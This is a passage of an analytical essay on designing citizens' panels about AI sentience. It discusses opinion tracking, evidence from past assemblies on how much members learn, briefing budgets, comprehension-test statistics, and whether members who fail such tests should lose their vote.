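Experience outside the sessions may also change panelists' opinions. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes a study in which people who used chatbots more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. Heavy use may encourage the belief, or people who already hold it may enjoy chatbots more. Either way, organisers need to know if panelists start using chatbots during the process, as many people did around Meta's forum.

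The same study suggested that laypeople do not understand consciousness the way neuroscientists and psychologists do. This can make panelists appear to change their opinion when they have only learned what a word means. A panelist who takes "conscious" to mean "able to respond sensibly" might give today's chatbots a 70 per cent chance of being conscious in the first survey, then 5 per cent once the briefing has explained the term, with no change in their beliefs about chatbots. Printing the definition above the question in every survey reduces this problem but will not remove it.

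### A tracking plan

Organisers should ask separately about sentience, confidence and precautions, because the answer to one can change while the others stay the same. Nobody has tried the suggested wording below on a panel.

| What to track | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about sentience | How likely is it that the AI system described here can have experiences that feel good or bad? | 0 to 100 per cent, a range, or "I would rather not give a number" |
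| Confidence | How likely is it that more evidence would change your answer a lot? | Five points, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Preferred precautions | How strongly do you support or oppose each of these options? | 0 to 10 for each option, then a ranking |
| Reason for any change | If your answers have changed since the last survey, what changed them? | One or two sentences |

Members would take the survey before receiving any material, on arrival, after the expert sessions, after the small-group discussions and just before the final vote. The description of the system and the wording of the questions must stay the same. Each survey should also include a few quiz questions on what members have just heard, and ask whether they have used a chatbot or followed news about AI sentience since the previous one. The control group would take the first and last surveys.

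Answering five surveys may influence the opinions they measure, because people may repeat an earlier answer to appear consistent. To limit this, organisers can give each of the three middle surveys to a different random third of the panel. They lose some detail about individuals but can still see when the panel's opinions changed. Facilitators should not see anyone's answers.

Separate questions make some puzzling results easier to interpret. If support for precautions rises while belief in sentience stays at 10 per cent, members may have accepted the argument that a small chance justifies some care, and they should mention it in their written reasons. If belief rises from 10 to 30 per cent and support for precautions does not, many may want stronger evidence before they act. If belief stays the same but members become less confident, they may have learned how deeply the experts disagree.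 A survey that asked only about policy would not detect this loss of confidence.

A sudden jump in opinion needs attention before the panel votes. Suppose belief in sentience rises by 20 points after a session with a talking robot, while the quiz answers stay the same and the written reasons are mostly about how sad the robot seemed. The organisers can then invite an expert back to explain what the robot's behaviour does and does not show, and survey the panel again.

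## How much panels on other difficult subjects have learned, and in how many hours

Judging by panels on other subjects, three weekends are probably enough to prepare members to choose between precautions, but not to challenge the experts' findings. This judgement is tentative, because researchers have measured learning least carefully in the panels that lasted longest. The evidence from assemblies that met over several months is mostly members' own ratings of what they knew, while the most rigorous test followed a discussion of about an hour.

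### Assemblies that met for months

In 2020, Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 randomly selected people to consider how the United Kingdom should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Six parliamentary committees had commissioned the assembly. The organisers planned four weekends in a Birmingham hotel, but when the pandemic began they replaced the last with three shorter weekends online.

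*Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) describes the programme session by session. Most of the teaching was on the first two weekends. Over the whole assembly, each member heard eight panels of speakers, on subjects ranging from the basics of climate change to ways of removing greenhouse gases from the air. Assuming each panel took an hour and a half with questions, members had about 12 hours of briefing. They also heard experts present policy options on the third weekend.

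The organisers told members in advance whether each speaker was an "informant", who had to give a balanced account, or an "advocate", who could argue for a view. A panel on AI sentience could use the same labels to distinguish a neuroscientist who explains all five theories from one who defends a favourite. Members also had a session on weighing conflicting evidence before they heard most of the speakers' evidence.

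The evaluators tested members' knowledge with only four true-or-false statements. One was that burning fossil fuels is the main cause of rising carbon dioxide levels, and another was that climate change makes heavy downpours less frequent. Members gave more correct answers at the end than at the start. But the evaluators had taken all four statements from material presented on the first weekend, so the quiz could not measure what members learned later about home heating or carbon capture, or whether they could compare two policies.

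Members also rated their own knowledge of climate change. The percentages below come from a later briefing by Elstub, Carrick and Allan, in *After Climate Assembly UK*.

| Survey | Knew "a lot" or "a great deal" | Knew "only a little" or "nothing at all" |
|---|---|---|
| Start of first weekend | 10% | 48% |
| End of second weekend | 48% | 8% |
| End of third weekend | 59% | 12% |
| End of the assembly | 44% | 5% |

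The average rating was almost the same at the end of the second weekend as at the end of the assembly. Two weekends were apparently enough for most members to feel reasonably well informed, and the later ones were largely for discussion and voting. But of the 78 members whose first and last ratings the evaluators could compare, 32 did not report knowing more at the end.

Parliament's question was so broad that the organisers split the members into three groups, which studied travel, homes, and food and shopping separately. Members often complained about the split. They didn't vote on the other groups' recommendations, because the organisers thought members knew too little about those topics. One member lost track of the discussion between the second and third weekends and refused to take part in a vote. There was also concern that not everyone knew what they were voting for. Elstub and colleagues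 concluded that four weekends were too few for a climate assembly.

Organisers of a panel on AI sentience would be mistaken to save time in the same way, by giving each group one or two theories to study, because members who had studied only global workspace theory could not see why its answers conflict with those of integrated information theory.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality held its first full meeting in February 2020 and seven more online between October 2020 and April 2021. Suiter, Park and colleagues (2021) asked members before and after the process how well informed they felt about six issues, on a scale from 1 to 10 (*Evaluation Report of the Irish Citizens’ Assembly on Gender Equality*). The average rose on all six. Members had felt least informed about the role of gender in the Irish constitution, and the average rose most on that issue, from 4.9 to 8.1. It rose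 least, from 6.4 to 8.1, on equal pay and opportunity, the issue they had felt best informed about.

Depending on the issue, between 7 and 13 of the 54 members who answered both surveys felt no better informed afterwards, or felt less informed. They may have learned nothing, or they may have overestimated their knowledge at the start. The 54 were probably keener than the average member. The organisers replaced 37 of the 99 members during the process, and only 38 attended every meeting. When members miss meetings or join late, the scheduled hours overstate how much briefing they received.

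The evaluators had planned to assess how members formed reasoned opinions but had to drop this, partly because of the pandemic. Their interviews give some idea of what members learned. One woman arrived certain that the constitution's article on a woman's place in the home had to be removed. She said she had not known how deep the argument went until the discussions. She may still have wanted the same outcome, but for better reasons, and a scale of how informed members feel cannot record that change.

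An earlier Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion. In *Measuring epistemic deliberation on polarized issues*, Suiter, Farrell and colleagues analysed its discussions for cognitive complexity, which is roughly how many distinct considerations a speaker recognises and how well the speaker connects them. Members showed a more complex grasp of abortion than the experts and politicians who discussed it in a parliamentary committee. This is encouraging because it concerns how members used what they had heard. But committee speakers adapt to a setting of conflict and strategy, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in setting. It also does not show how members would have talked before the briefing.

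Analysing a panel's discussions is a useful supplement to a quiz, and other assemblies have recorded theirs. For the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, researchers recorded small-group conversations and surveyed members before the start and after each weekend. Similar recordings from a panel on AI sentience would show whether anyone mentioned a theory of consciousness after the experts had left the room.

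Climate assemblies elsewhere seem to have had similar results. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review by the British research centre CAST, draws on 25 academic publications about national climate assemblies and concludes that taking part can increase members' knowledge of climate change. But if much of that evidence is as thin as four quiz statements and a self-rating, the conclusion is less certain than the number of publications makes it seem.

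### An hour with a member of Congress

The strongest evidence that ordinary people can learn quickly comes from an experiment in summer 2006, when 12 members of the US House of Representatives discussed immigration online with randomly drawn groups of their constituents. *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, 2011) covers 20 of these sessions, each with 8 to 30 constituents. For 35 minutes, the constituents typed questions and the politician answered aloud. The politician then left, and the constituents talked in a chat room for 25 minutes.

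The researchers randomly assigned constituents to read a short background text and join a session, to read the text only, or to do neither. A week after each session, people in all three groups answered six factual questions, such as how many immigrants were in the country illegally and whether that was a felony. Before the experiment, 18 to 35 per cent had answered each question correctly, close to what guessing would produce. The politicians did not know about the quiz, so they could not prepare people for it.

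The table gives the estimated differences in knowledge in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. The last column shows how far each difference would lift a person who started in the middle.

| Comparison | Difference | A person in the middle would move up to |
|---|---|---|
| Session and reading, against neither | 0.61 | the 73rd percentile |
| Session and reading, against reading only | 0.36 | the 63rd percentile |
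| Reading only, against neither | 0.25 | the 60th percentile |

These effects are substantial for one hour and a short text, but they are uncertain. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.84. Only 37 per cent of the people invited to a session took part, so the researchers had to use a statistical model to allow for those who stayed away or ignored the later survey.

People who knew little about politics beforehand gained about as much from the sessions as people who knew a lot, so the gap between them did not widen. That is good news for a panel chosen by lot, many of whose members will never have read anything about neuroscience.

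Most of the learning apparently happened outside the sessions. In an average session, participants mentioned the correct answers to only about two of the six questions, and people in sessions where more answers came up did not learn noticeably more. People who had joined a session were 9 percentage points more likely to talk about immigration with someone outside the experiment than those who had only read the text. Esterling and colleagues conclude that the prospect of questioning their representative made people pay more attention to the subject elsewhere.

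If the same is true of panels, the weeks between meetings may matter as much as the meetings. Members who know they must give Parliament a verdict on AI sentience have a strong reason to read about it at home. But while an American who became curious about immigration in 2006 could find the relevant figures in a newspaper, a panelist who searches for "AI consciousness" will find company executives arguing, chatbots talking about their feelings and some false claims stated with confidence. Organisers should therefore send members home with good reading and a contact who will answer their questions, then ask at the next meeting what else they have read.

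### Unfamiliar rules, genome editing and AI

British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform is an unusually good match in one respect, because its members had to compare several abstract systems that few of them knew anything about. In 2004 the provincial government asked 160 randomly chosen residents whether to keep the existing way of electing the legislature. They met to learn every other weekend from January to March, attended public hearings in May and June, and deliberated in the autumn. Simon Fraser University's *How a Canadian Innovation Sparked Global Democratic Change* describes nearly a year of learning about electoral systems and listening to more than 3,000 fellow citizens.

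The learning phase of the BC Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform took about six weekends. If each weekend included ten hours of lectures and group discussion, members had about 60 hours before the hearings began. The assembly's technical report lists visiting speakers on how to choose an electoral system, what effects different systems have and why people vote.

The members recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and surplus votes pass to lower choices. Few of them had heard of it before they began. They probably had to learn a good deal to settle on such a complicated system, but the choice is only indirect evidence. Some may have understood how the votes transfer, while others trusted a lecturer or a well-informed neighbour. To find out, testers would have to give each member a small pile of ballots and ask who won.

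Genome editing is closer to AI sentience in another way, since it combines difficult science with strong moral disagreement. The Australian citizens' jury on genome editing met for four days, and its members' reasons and preferences became more consistent than those of a control group. Four days were evidently enough for jurors to connect what they valued with what they wanted done, but the measure did not test whether they understood the genetics.

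The genome-editing panels that persuaded Birch were public dialogues held in 2021 and 2022 with involvement from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. His account is one participant's impression, unsupported by any test of what the panel members understood. Experts at such events hear little from people who are lost, because they tend to keep quiet.

Meta's 2023 forum on AI tested participants' knowledge, and their scores rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the country. More recent research on AI panels has often addressed questions other than learning. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart observed a citizens' panel on AI that the Belgian presidency of the Council of the European Union held in Brussels over three weekends in early 2024. The programme included trade-show-style demonstrations of AI products. Petit and Oleart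 argue that the organisers framed the subject in a way that built support for existing policy and suited large technology companies.

That criticism applies to learning as well as to politics, because members who learn everything in a slanted briefing can get full marks on a quiz about it. Demonstrations also take time. On a panel about sentience, an hour with a charming chatbot would probably teach members more about the product than about consciousness.

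In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) studied a jury of about 20 Brussels residents who considered how an imagined AI system should decide which households get electricity during a shortage. They surveyed jurors before and after and analysed 24 hours of transcripts, mainly to see how the jury format affects ethical reasoning. They found that the format helped people without expertise to be heard, but narrowed the problem jurors could discuss. The jury's question resembles the one Birch would give a panel on AI sentience, because jurors could discuss priorities and limits without knowing how to program the system.

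### What members remember later

Panel members can forget part of their briefing before they vote. The Belgian panel's three weekends were spread over eight weeks, from 24 February to 21 April. On a similar timetable, members who learned about the theories of consciousness on the first day would vote on precautions about two months later.

Tested knowledge can fade within eight weeks. The German students who learned to revise probabilities with a double tree had lost about a quarter of their improvement by then, and the Omagh parents lost more than half of their lead over the control group within a month.

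By contrast, Climate Assembly UK members' ratings of their own knowledge rose after the assembly. In April 2021, almost a year after it ended, 60 per cent of the members who answered a survey said they knew "a lot" or "a great deal" about climate change, compared with 44 per cent at the end. In September 2022 the figure was 56 per cent. The *Annexes* to the briefing by Involve, the charity that ran the assembly, show that the average rating rose in the first year by more than chance would explain.

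Some of this may be due to who answered the later surveys. Ninety-nine members had completed surveys during the assembly, but only 75 answered in 2021 and 62 in 2022. Those 62 were older, more rural and better educated than the original group. Members had also kept learning. Of those who answered at least one of the later surveys, 68 per cent said they now paid more attention to climate change in the news, and 59 per cent had tried to educate themselves about it. One had completed three courses, and another had gone to work for the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government.

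The follow-up therefore shows that an assembly can start a lasting interest, but not how much members remember of what the experts told them in Birmingham. People may also feel more knowledgeable as they forget the details and remember only a few strong conclusions. Members of a panel on AI sentience who forget the theories but remember that "scientists are worried" could rate their understanding highly and be quite wrong about what the experts said.

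Organisers can deal with forgetting during the process by repeating the main points at the start of each weekend. Forgetting after the process matters only if the panel meets again. Birch thinks society should revisit decisions about precautions periodically, and whenever significant new evidence emerges. Members who return after a year should take the quiz before anyone presents the new evidence, so that organisers know how much of the old briefing to repeat.

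### A budget for three weekends

Suppose a panel on AI sentience meets for three weekends, six hours a day, for a total of 36 hours. If a third of that time goes to briefing, members have 12 hours to learn everything they need to know and 24 hours for discussion, drafting, tests and voting.

The division below is illustrative. The middle column is for a panel that only chooses precautions for a system experts have already declared a sentience candidate. The last column is for a panel that may also challenge that finding.

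| Subject of the briefing | Hours to choose precautions | Hours to challenge the finding too |
|---|---|---|
| What consciousness and sentience mean | 1 | 1 |
| The five theories and why their supporters disagree | 2.5 | 6 |
| How AI systems work, and what a chatbot's words can show | 2 | 3 |
| Reading and comparing probabilities | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| What the experts found, and where they used their judgement | 1 | 3 |
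| Policy options, with their costs and likely effects | 3 | 3 |
| Explaining again whatever the tests show to be unclear | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **19** |

In the 12-hour version, each theory gets half an hour, enough for a ten-minute explanation, some questions and a quick round in which members explain the theory back to a facilitator. Members would probably learn the theory's main claim and what it implies for computers, but not how to judge the evidence for it. In the longer version, each theory gets 72 minutes, which also leaves time for a supporter and a critic to speak and for members to work through an unfamiliar example.

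If briefing still takes up a third of the programme, 19 hours of briefing would require a programme of 57 hours, or nearly five weekends. Organisers who have only three weekends could spend more than half of the time on briefing, but members would then have only 17 hours to discuss what they heard, write recommendations and vote. It would be better to give the panel a narrower question.

The next table compares the hours in this plan with those of other processes. The hours for Climate Assembly UK and British Columbia are the estimates explained above.

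| Process | Subject | Time | Main evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sessions with members of Congress | Immigration | 1 hour, plus reading | Six questions, compared with two control groups |
| Deliberative poll in Manchester | Crime | 11 hours of sessions, plus a booklet | Quiz score up by 10 points |
| Climate Assembly UK | Reaching net zero | About 12 hours of briefing | Four statements and self-ratings |
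| Proposed panel | AI sentience | 12 or 19 hours of briefing | None yet |
| British Columbia assembly | Electoral systems | About 60 hours of learning | Choice of an unfamiliar system |

The Manchester and British Columbia figures include small-group discussion, so they overstate the hours of briefing compared with the other rows. Even if only half of British Columbia's learning phase was teaching, its members had about 30 hours of teaching on a subject where nobody disputes how the systems work. Members of the proposed panel would have 12 hours, like those of Climate Assembly UK, where the evaluators thought the whole process was too short. The people who talked to members of Congress did learn a measurable amount in one hour, but they learned isolated facts, and a panel on AI sentience has to learn how several ideas fit together.

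### From climate science to theories of consciousness

Members of a climate assembly learn facts that nearly all the relevant scientists accept. When an expert tells them that the planet will continue to warm until emissions reach net zero, they can accept this and go on to discuss what should be done. Members of a panel on AI sentience will hear one expert say that a machine could be conscious if it ran the right program, and another say that no program could be enough. They have to remember both claims without treating either as established.

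Electoral systems, like theories of consciousness, come in rival versions, but anyone can try them out. A member who is unsure how the single transferable vote works can count some ballots and see the result. No similar exercise would let a member see whether a global workspace produces consciousness. The vocabulary of consciousness science is also harder, because words such as "integrated", "recurrent" and "higher-order" sound familiar or vaguely technical, but beginners can't guess what they mean in this field. Organisers should therefore expect members to learn less per hour than they would about climate or electoral reform.

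Panels on animal sentience or brain organoids would be closer comparisons. Organoids are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory, and a panel on them would have to hear about some of the same theories. But good results from an organoid panel might overstate how much a panel on AI would learn. Birch proposes that an organoid should count as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to cycles of sleep and waking, which most people can picture. For AI, he proposes looking for signs that a system has recreated, through learning rather than by design, features that theories such as global workspace theory associate with consciousness. Lay people need to know something about both the theory and the AI system to understand what the experts are looking for.

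A panel on AI sentience has some advantages. Its subject is narrower than reaching net zero, which involves cars, boilers, farming, forests and power stations, so all the members can attend the same briefings. Most members will also start with very little knowledge of the theories, and beginners can make large gains quickly, as some of the New Haven groups did in a morning on tax sharing.

Most importantly, members need to learn only as much as their task requires. A panel can choose precautions without deciding which theory of consciousness is true, just as a climate assembly can do its work without building a climate model. Twelve hours is reasonable for choosing precautions, provided the organisers test members halfway through and leave time to correct any misunderstandings.

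None of these panels taught its members theories of consciousness and then tested them, which is the main gap in this comparison. Organisers could begin to fill it for a small fraction of the cost of a panel. They could recruit 120 people who will not serve on the panel and randomly assign them to three groups of 40. One group would receive the two and a half hours on theories from the shorter plan, another the six hours from the longer plan, and the third no lesson. Everyone would take the same quiz and explain two theories in their own words, once on the day and again eight weeks later.

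If people given the short lesson can say which theories rule out consciousness in ordinary computers, and why, the organisers can keep to three weekends. If only those given six hours can, the organisers will need to book more time or ask the panel an easier question. If neither group can, more hours of the same teaching would probably not help, and the briefers should rewrite the lesson before anyone sends out invitations.

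## Deciding how much weight a verdict deserves

Suppose a panel has met for three weekends, voted on legal protections for AI systems and taken a final comprehension test, and the scores are mediocre. The organisers could brief the panel again and repeat the test, withhold the verdict until the panel as a whole reaches a comprehension threshold, or publish the scores beside the verdict and let readers judge. These three options work well together. The organisers could also leave out the votes of members who failed, but that is the worst option because a short test misjudges too many people and the members it removes will not be a random sample of the panel.

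### Four ways to use the scores

One argument for excluding members who misunderstood the briefing is that they can decide the result if enough of them share the same mistake. A member who believes that scientists have proved that chatbots suffer has the same vote as one who followed everything. But organisers take great care to draw a panel that resembles the population, and if they remove 60 of 150 members, they can no longer claim that it does.

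Low scores are often a result of poor teaching, which organisers can try to correct by briefing the panel again. To do this, they have to keep a session free and write new questions for a second test. Every member should take the second test, because if only those who failed the first take it, some will pass by luck and the panel will seem to have learned more than it has.

Setting a minimum average score for the whole panel gives organisers a reason to teach well, since they may have no verdict to deliver if the panel falls short. But panels that score 69 and 71 per cent understand about equally well, and a threshold of 70 would suppress only the first panel's verdict. Members who expect to lose the vote could also block the verdict by answering badly on purpose. In a panel of 150 whose members would otherwise average 70 per cent, ten people scoring zero would lower the average to about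 65. When a panel misses the threshold, publishing its verdict with a prominent warning is therefore safer than suppressing it.

Publishing the panel's scores requires almost no money or effort and takes away nobody's vote, but they should always appear next to the scores of a control group that had no briefing. Without that comparison, "The panel scored 64 per cent" could become a headline about ignorant citizens, even if the control group scored 35.

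The body that commissions the panel, such as a parliamentary committee, should hear from sceptics and believers, developers and campaigners, then publish its rule for weighing the verdict before the invitations go out. Nobody will know yet how the panel will vote, so nobody can pick the rule that suits them. After the vote, ministers will find the same scores alarming or reassuring depending on whether they like the verdict. Panel members could also have a say. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines* (2022) describe how Healthy Democracy, the organisation behind Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, sets up small committees of members to design their own evaluation.

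### Why pass marks misjudge individuals

Imagine a very large pool of questions covering everything a panelist needs to understand. A member who "masters 80 per cent" can answer 80 per cent of that pool. Testers draw ten questions at random and set the pass mark at seven. If *p* is the share of the pool that a member has mastered, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 7, 8, 9 and 10 right:

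P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways the member can get exactly *k* of the ten questions right. For *p* = 0.8 the sum is 0.88, so a member who deserves to pass fails about 12 per cent of the time. For *p* = 0.6 it is 0.38, so a member who falls short of the standard passes about 38 per cent of the time. These figures assume that nobody guesses. If the questions have four options and members guess whenever they don't know, the 38 per cent rises to 65 per cent.

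A longer test with the same pass mark of 70 per cent makes fewer mistakes.

| Questions | Pass mark | Masters 80%, but fails | Masters 60%, but passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 38% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 25% |
| 40 | 28 | 4% | 13% |

Even with 40 questions, which would take most people at least half an hour, about one in eight of the weaker members would pass. Allowing retakes would let more of them pass. A member who has mastered 60 per cent of the material and takes two different ten-question tests has a 62 per cent chance of passing at least one.

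A panel's average score is much steadier than one member's score. If every member has mastered 60 per cent of the material, one member's score on ten questions will typically be about 15 points above or below 60. Across 150 members, most of these chance differences cancel out, and the average will typically be within about one point of 60.

This works only if the members' luck is independent. If they all answer the same ten questions and those happen to be hard, all their scores drop together. Suppose the share of members who know the answer typically varies by 20 points from one question to another. A panel's average on ten questions is then uncertain by about six points, however many members it has. Testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing 60 questions and giving each member a different selection of ten. Then 25 members answer each question, and the uncertainty from the choice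 of questions falls below three points.

An average can also hide a split. A panel in which half the members score 90 per cent and half score 30 has the same average as one where everybody scores 60, but 75 people in the first panel understood very little. A threshold should therefore set both a minimum average and the share of members who must understand each essential point, such as the difference between "may be sentient" and "is sentient".

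### Setting the threshold

A pass mark of 70 per cent is only a convention. *Enhancing standard setting*, a guide for judges of medical exams, points out that it passes people who understand little if the questions are easy and fails people who understand enough if the questions are hard. Examiners have developed more than 30 methods for choosing a better mark. The Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, has attracted the most attention, according to *Intra standard setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*.

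In Angoff's method, expert judges read each question and estimate the probability that a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, would answer it correctly. Suppose a judge estimates 0.6 for a question about moving a chatbot to new chips, 0.8 for one about a chatbot's denial that it has feelings, and 0.7 for one about what a sentience candidate is. Together, these questions add 2.1 marks to that judge's pass mark. Adding up a judge's estimates for all the questions gives that judge's pass mark, and the test's pass mark is the average across judges.

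Suppose five judges propose pass marks of 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5 out of ten. The average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. Ricker treats that standard deviation as the uncertainty of the final mark. The usual formula for the error of an average divides it by the square root of the number of judges, which gives about 0.35. On either figure, the judges cannot settle whether the pass mark should be six or seven. The choice greatly affects individuals, because lowering the mark from seven to six raises the chance of passing from 38 to 63 per cent for someone who has mastered 60 per cent of the material.

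*Enhancing standard setting* notes that researchers have questioned the method's reliability. Even a single judge's estimates may be inconsistent with each other. Judges agree more when they start from a shared description of the borderline candidate, and they tend to set higher marks after discussing their estimates.

Judging a panel on AI sentience is harder because nobody has met a borderline panelist, whereas medical teachers have met hundreds of borderline students. The judges would have to write a description of one, perhaps "someone who understands just enough to choose between precautions for a system that experts have declared a sentience candidate", and check their estimates against the pilot results. The judges should include a few people who have served on other citizens' panels, because consciousness scientists may have forgotten how hard their subject is for a beginner.

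Angoff estimates are more useful for judging a panel than for judging its members. If the judges expect 70 per cent of borderline panelists to know what a sentience candidate is, and only 55 per cent of the panel answers correctly, the organisers know to teach that point again without having to decide whether any particular member passed.

### Comparing the votes of members who passed and failed

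Organisers can still use individual scores to test whether the verdict depends on members who understood little. This is a sensitivity check, which repeats a calculation with some data removed or changed to see whether the result holds. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Favour the protection | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 44 | 90 | 49% |
| Did not pass | 43 | 60 | 72% |
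| Whole panel | 87 | 150 | 58% |

If everyone voted, the full panel supports the protection by 87 to 63, or 58 per cent, while the members who passed oppose it by 46 to 44. Support is 23 points lower among members who passed than among those who did not, a larger gap than chance alone would usually produce. Anyone who cites the 58 per cent should also mention this gap.

Informed members were almost evenly divided, so the table does not show that they opposed the protection. If two opponents had voted the other way, those who passed would have supported it too. The 90 who passed also do not all understand the subject. Suppose 66 members master 80 per cent of the material and 84 master 60 per cent. On a ten-question test with a pass mark of seven, about 58 of the first group and 32 of the second would pass, which makes 90. More than a third of the votes counted as informed would then come from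 people who fell short of the standard. If luck on the test is unrelated to opinion, such errors make informed and uninformed members look more alike than they are, so the true effect of understanding could be larger than 23 points.

It could also be zero. People who pass tests differ from people who fail them in education, age, first language and confidence with written questions, any of which may be related to opinions about AI. Here is one way the same votes could have come about.

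| | Passed, and favour | Did not pass, and favour |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a degree | 28 of 70 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Members without a degree | 16 of 20 (80%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Everyone | 44 of 90 (49%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |

Among graduates, those who passed and those who failed supported the protection equally, and among non-graduates they differed very little. The whole gap arises because graduates were more likely to pass and less likely to support the protection. Removing the members who failed would have removed 50 non-graduates and only 10 graduates, and that change in the panel's makeup would have reversed the verdict.

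Organisers can look for this kind of explanation by repeating the comparison within groups and by checking what the same members thought before the briefing. If 70 per cent of members who later failed and 50 per cent of those who later passed favoured protections when they arrived, their views already differed before the briefing.

Political scientists have a more systematic way to separate knowledge from other traits. In 1996 Larry Bartels used surveys from six American presidential elections to estimate how votes varied with political knowledge among people of the same age, sex, education and other characteristics. He then calculated how each person would have voted with the highest level of knowledge and everything else unchanged. By his estimate, incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did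 almost two points better. Scott Althaus later applied the same idea to policy opinions.

A simple version for the invented panel assumes that if the members who failed had understood, they would have voted like members with similar education who passed. Forty per cent of the 80 graduates is 32, and 80 per cent of the 70 non-graduates is 56, so the simulated vote is 88 out of 150, or 59 per cent. Excluding the members who failed gives 49 per cent. Both figures are meant to describe informed opinion and come from the same ballots.

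The simulation is the better of the two, but its results are weakly supported. It uses 20 non-graduates who passed to represent 50 who did not, and those 20 may be unusual in ways the survey missed, such as having a relative who works in computing. Bartels and Althaus had thousands of respondents and could allow for many traits at once, but a panel of 150 is too small for that. A model also cannot show whether people formed their opinions by understanding the subject or picked them up from people around them. The result belongs in an appendix to the verdict, with its margin of error, and should never replace the members' own votes.

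### Should members who fail lose their vote?

The philosopher Jason Brennan would object to this caution. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he starts with criminal trials. If a jury convicts a defendant because she is Romanian, its decision has no authority over her, and a court would probably order a retrial. Brennan generalises from such cases to a "competence principle", which the Oxford blog Practical Ethics quotes. It holds that it is unjust to forcibly take people's lives, liberty or property, or significantly change their prospects, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. Electorates make decisions with these effects, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury. A voter exam would be one way to provide it.

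Brennan accepts that restricting the vote is also unjust, because any basis for distributing political power has to be justifiable to all qualified points of view, and an exam would not be. But he argues that universal suffrage is more unjust.

His principle applies to a panel only as far as the panel has power. If Parliament had promised to enact whatever the members decided, a developer facing a ban could fairly complain that people who misunderstood the briefing had imposed it. If the panel only advises, its members don't coerce anyone, and the duty to be competent falls mainly on the legislators who act on the advice.

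Another reply is that people can reasonably disagree about what competence is, and so about what an exam should test. This is clear in the case of AI sentience, because a member who cannot explain any theory of consciousness may still have the knowledge of suffering that Birch wants panels to pool. He quotes W. E. B. Du Bois's defence of universal suffrage: "only the sufferer knows his sufferings."

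*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* takes up Brennan's account of legitimacy but argues that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. It proposes putting the main burden on political parties, because voters can easily do their part if every party offers a sound programme. Birch's shortlist of feasible options similarly limits the damage a confused panel member can do, but it gives whoever draws up the list power over the outcome.

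The political philosopher Claudio López-Guerra has considered an "enfranchisement lottery", which prepares voters instead of testing them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Democracy and Disenfranchisement* describes its two steps. A random draw first takes the vote away from everyone except a small sample that mirrors the electorate. The sample then goes through a "competence-building process" modelled on deliberative polls before it votes. López-Guerra's *The enfranchisement lottery* compares this scheme with universal suffrage entirely on expected consequences. The lottery would produce better-informed voters, but people are more likely to see elections as fair if everyone can vote, and this matters for stability. He judged universal suffrage superior, at least at first sight.

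A later article, *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, defends the lottery as an "undefeated option" against both democrats and supporters of rule by the knowledgeable. López-Guerra (2021) leaves open how large the sample would be and whether its members would deliberate face to face or only listen to experts. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* objects that giving the vote only to a very small random sample conflicts with basic democratic principles.

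A citizens' panel that advises a legislature keeps the more attractive part of this scheme, since its members prepare before they vote and everyone outside the panel keeps their ordinary political rights. If members do poorly on the comprehension test, briefing them again fits that model, but excluding them would turn the test into Brennan's exam.

### What political equality requires

The political equality of members also counts against excluding them, but organisers still have to care about what members understand. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood assess deliberative polls by the standards of the democratic theorist Robert Dahl. For Dahl, political equality means that everyone's interests receive equal consideration and that everyone has an equal right to say what their interests are. He holds that a democratic process must give people an equal vote at the decisive stage and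 "enlightened understanding", which means adequate and equal opportunities to find out which choice would best serve their interests.

A panel that counts every vote but teaches only its better-educated members violates the second requirement. O'Flynn and Sood collect evidence suggesting that this happens. Among participants who start out knowing little, those with more education learn more. Women and better-educated people read more of the briefing materials, and reading affects how much people learn. In two online deliberative polls, participants who already knew more spoke far more than the rest.

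Participants also learn more if their small group is more knowledgeable or more varied in its opinions. When organisers assign people to groups at random, a member's opportunity to learn depends partly on luck. Taking away a member's vote would be hard to justify if she failed because she sat at a quiet table where nobody had read the booklet.

O'Flynn and Sood recommend giving every group a similar mix of knowledge and opinion, and offering extra help, such as videos or sessions with an instructor, to members who find the material hard. Organisers could test members halfway through the process and offer this help to those with low scores, while it can still affect the vote.

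A defender of exclusion might reply that equality among 150 panelists matters less than the interests of everyone the decision will affect, including AI systems if they can suffer. This is a serious objection because those systems have no vote. But the argument supports whichever procedure leads to the best decision, and nobody has shown that a short quiz improves a panel's decisions. The invented panel shows how easily exclusion could reverse a verdict without making it better informed.

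### Why the public should accept a panel's verdict

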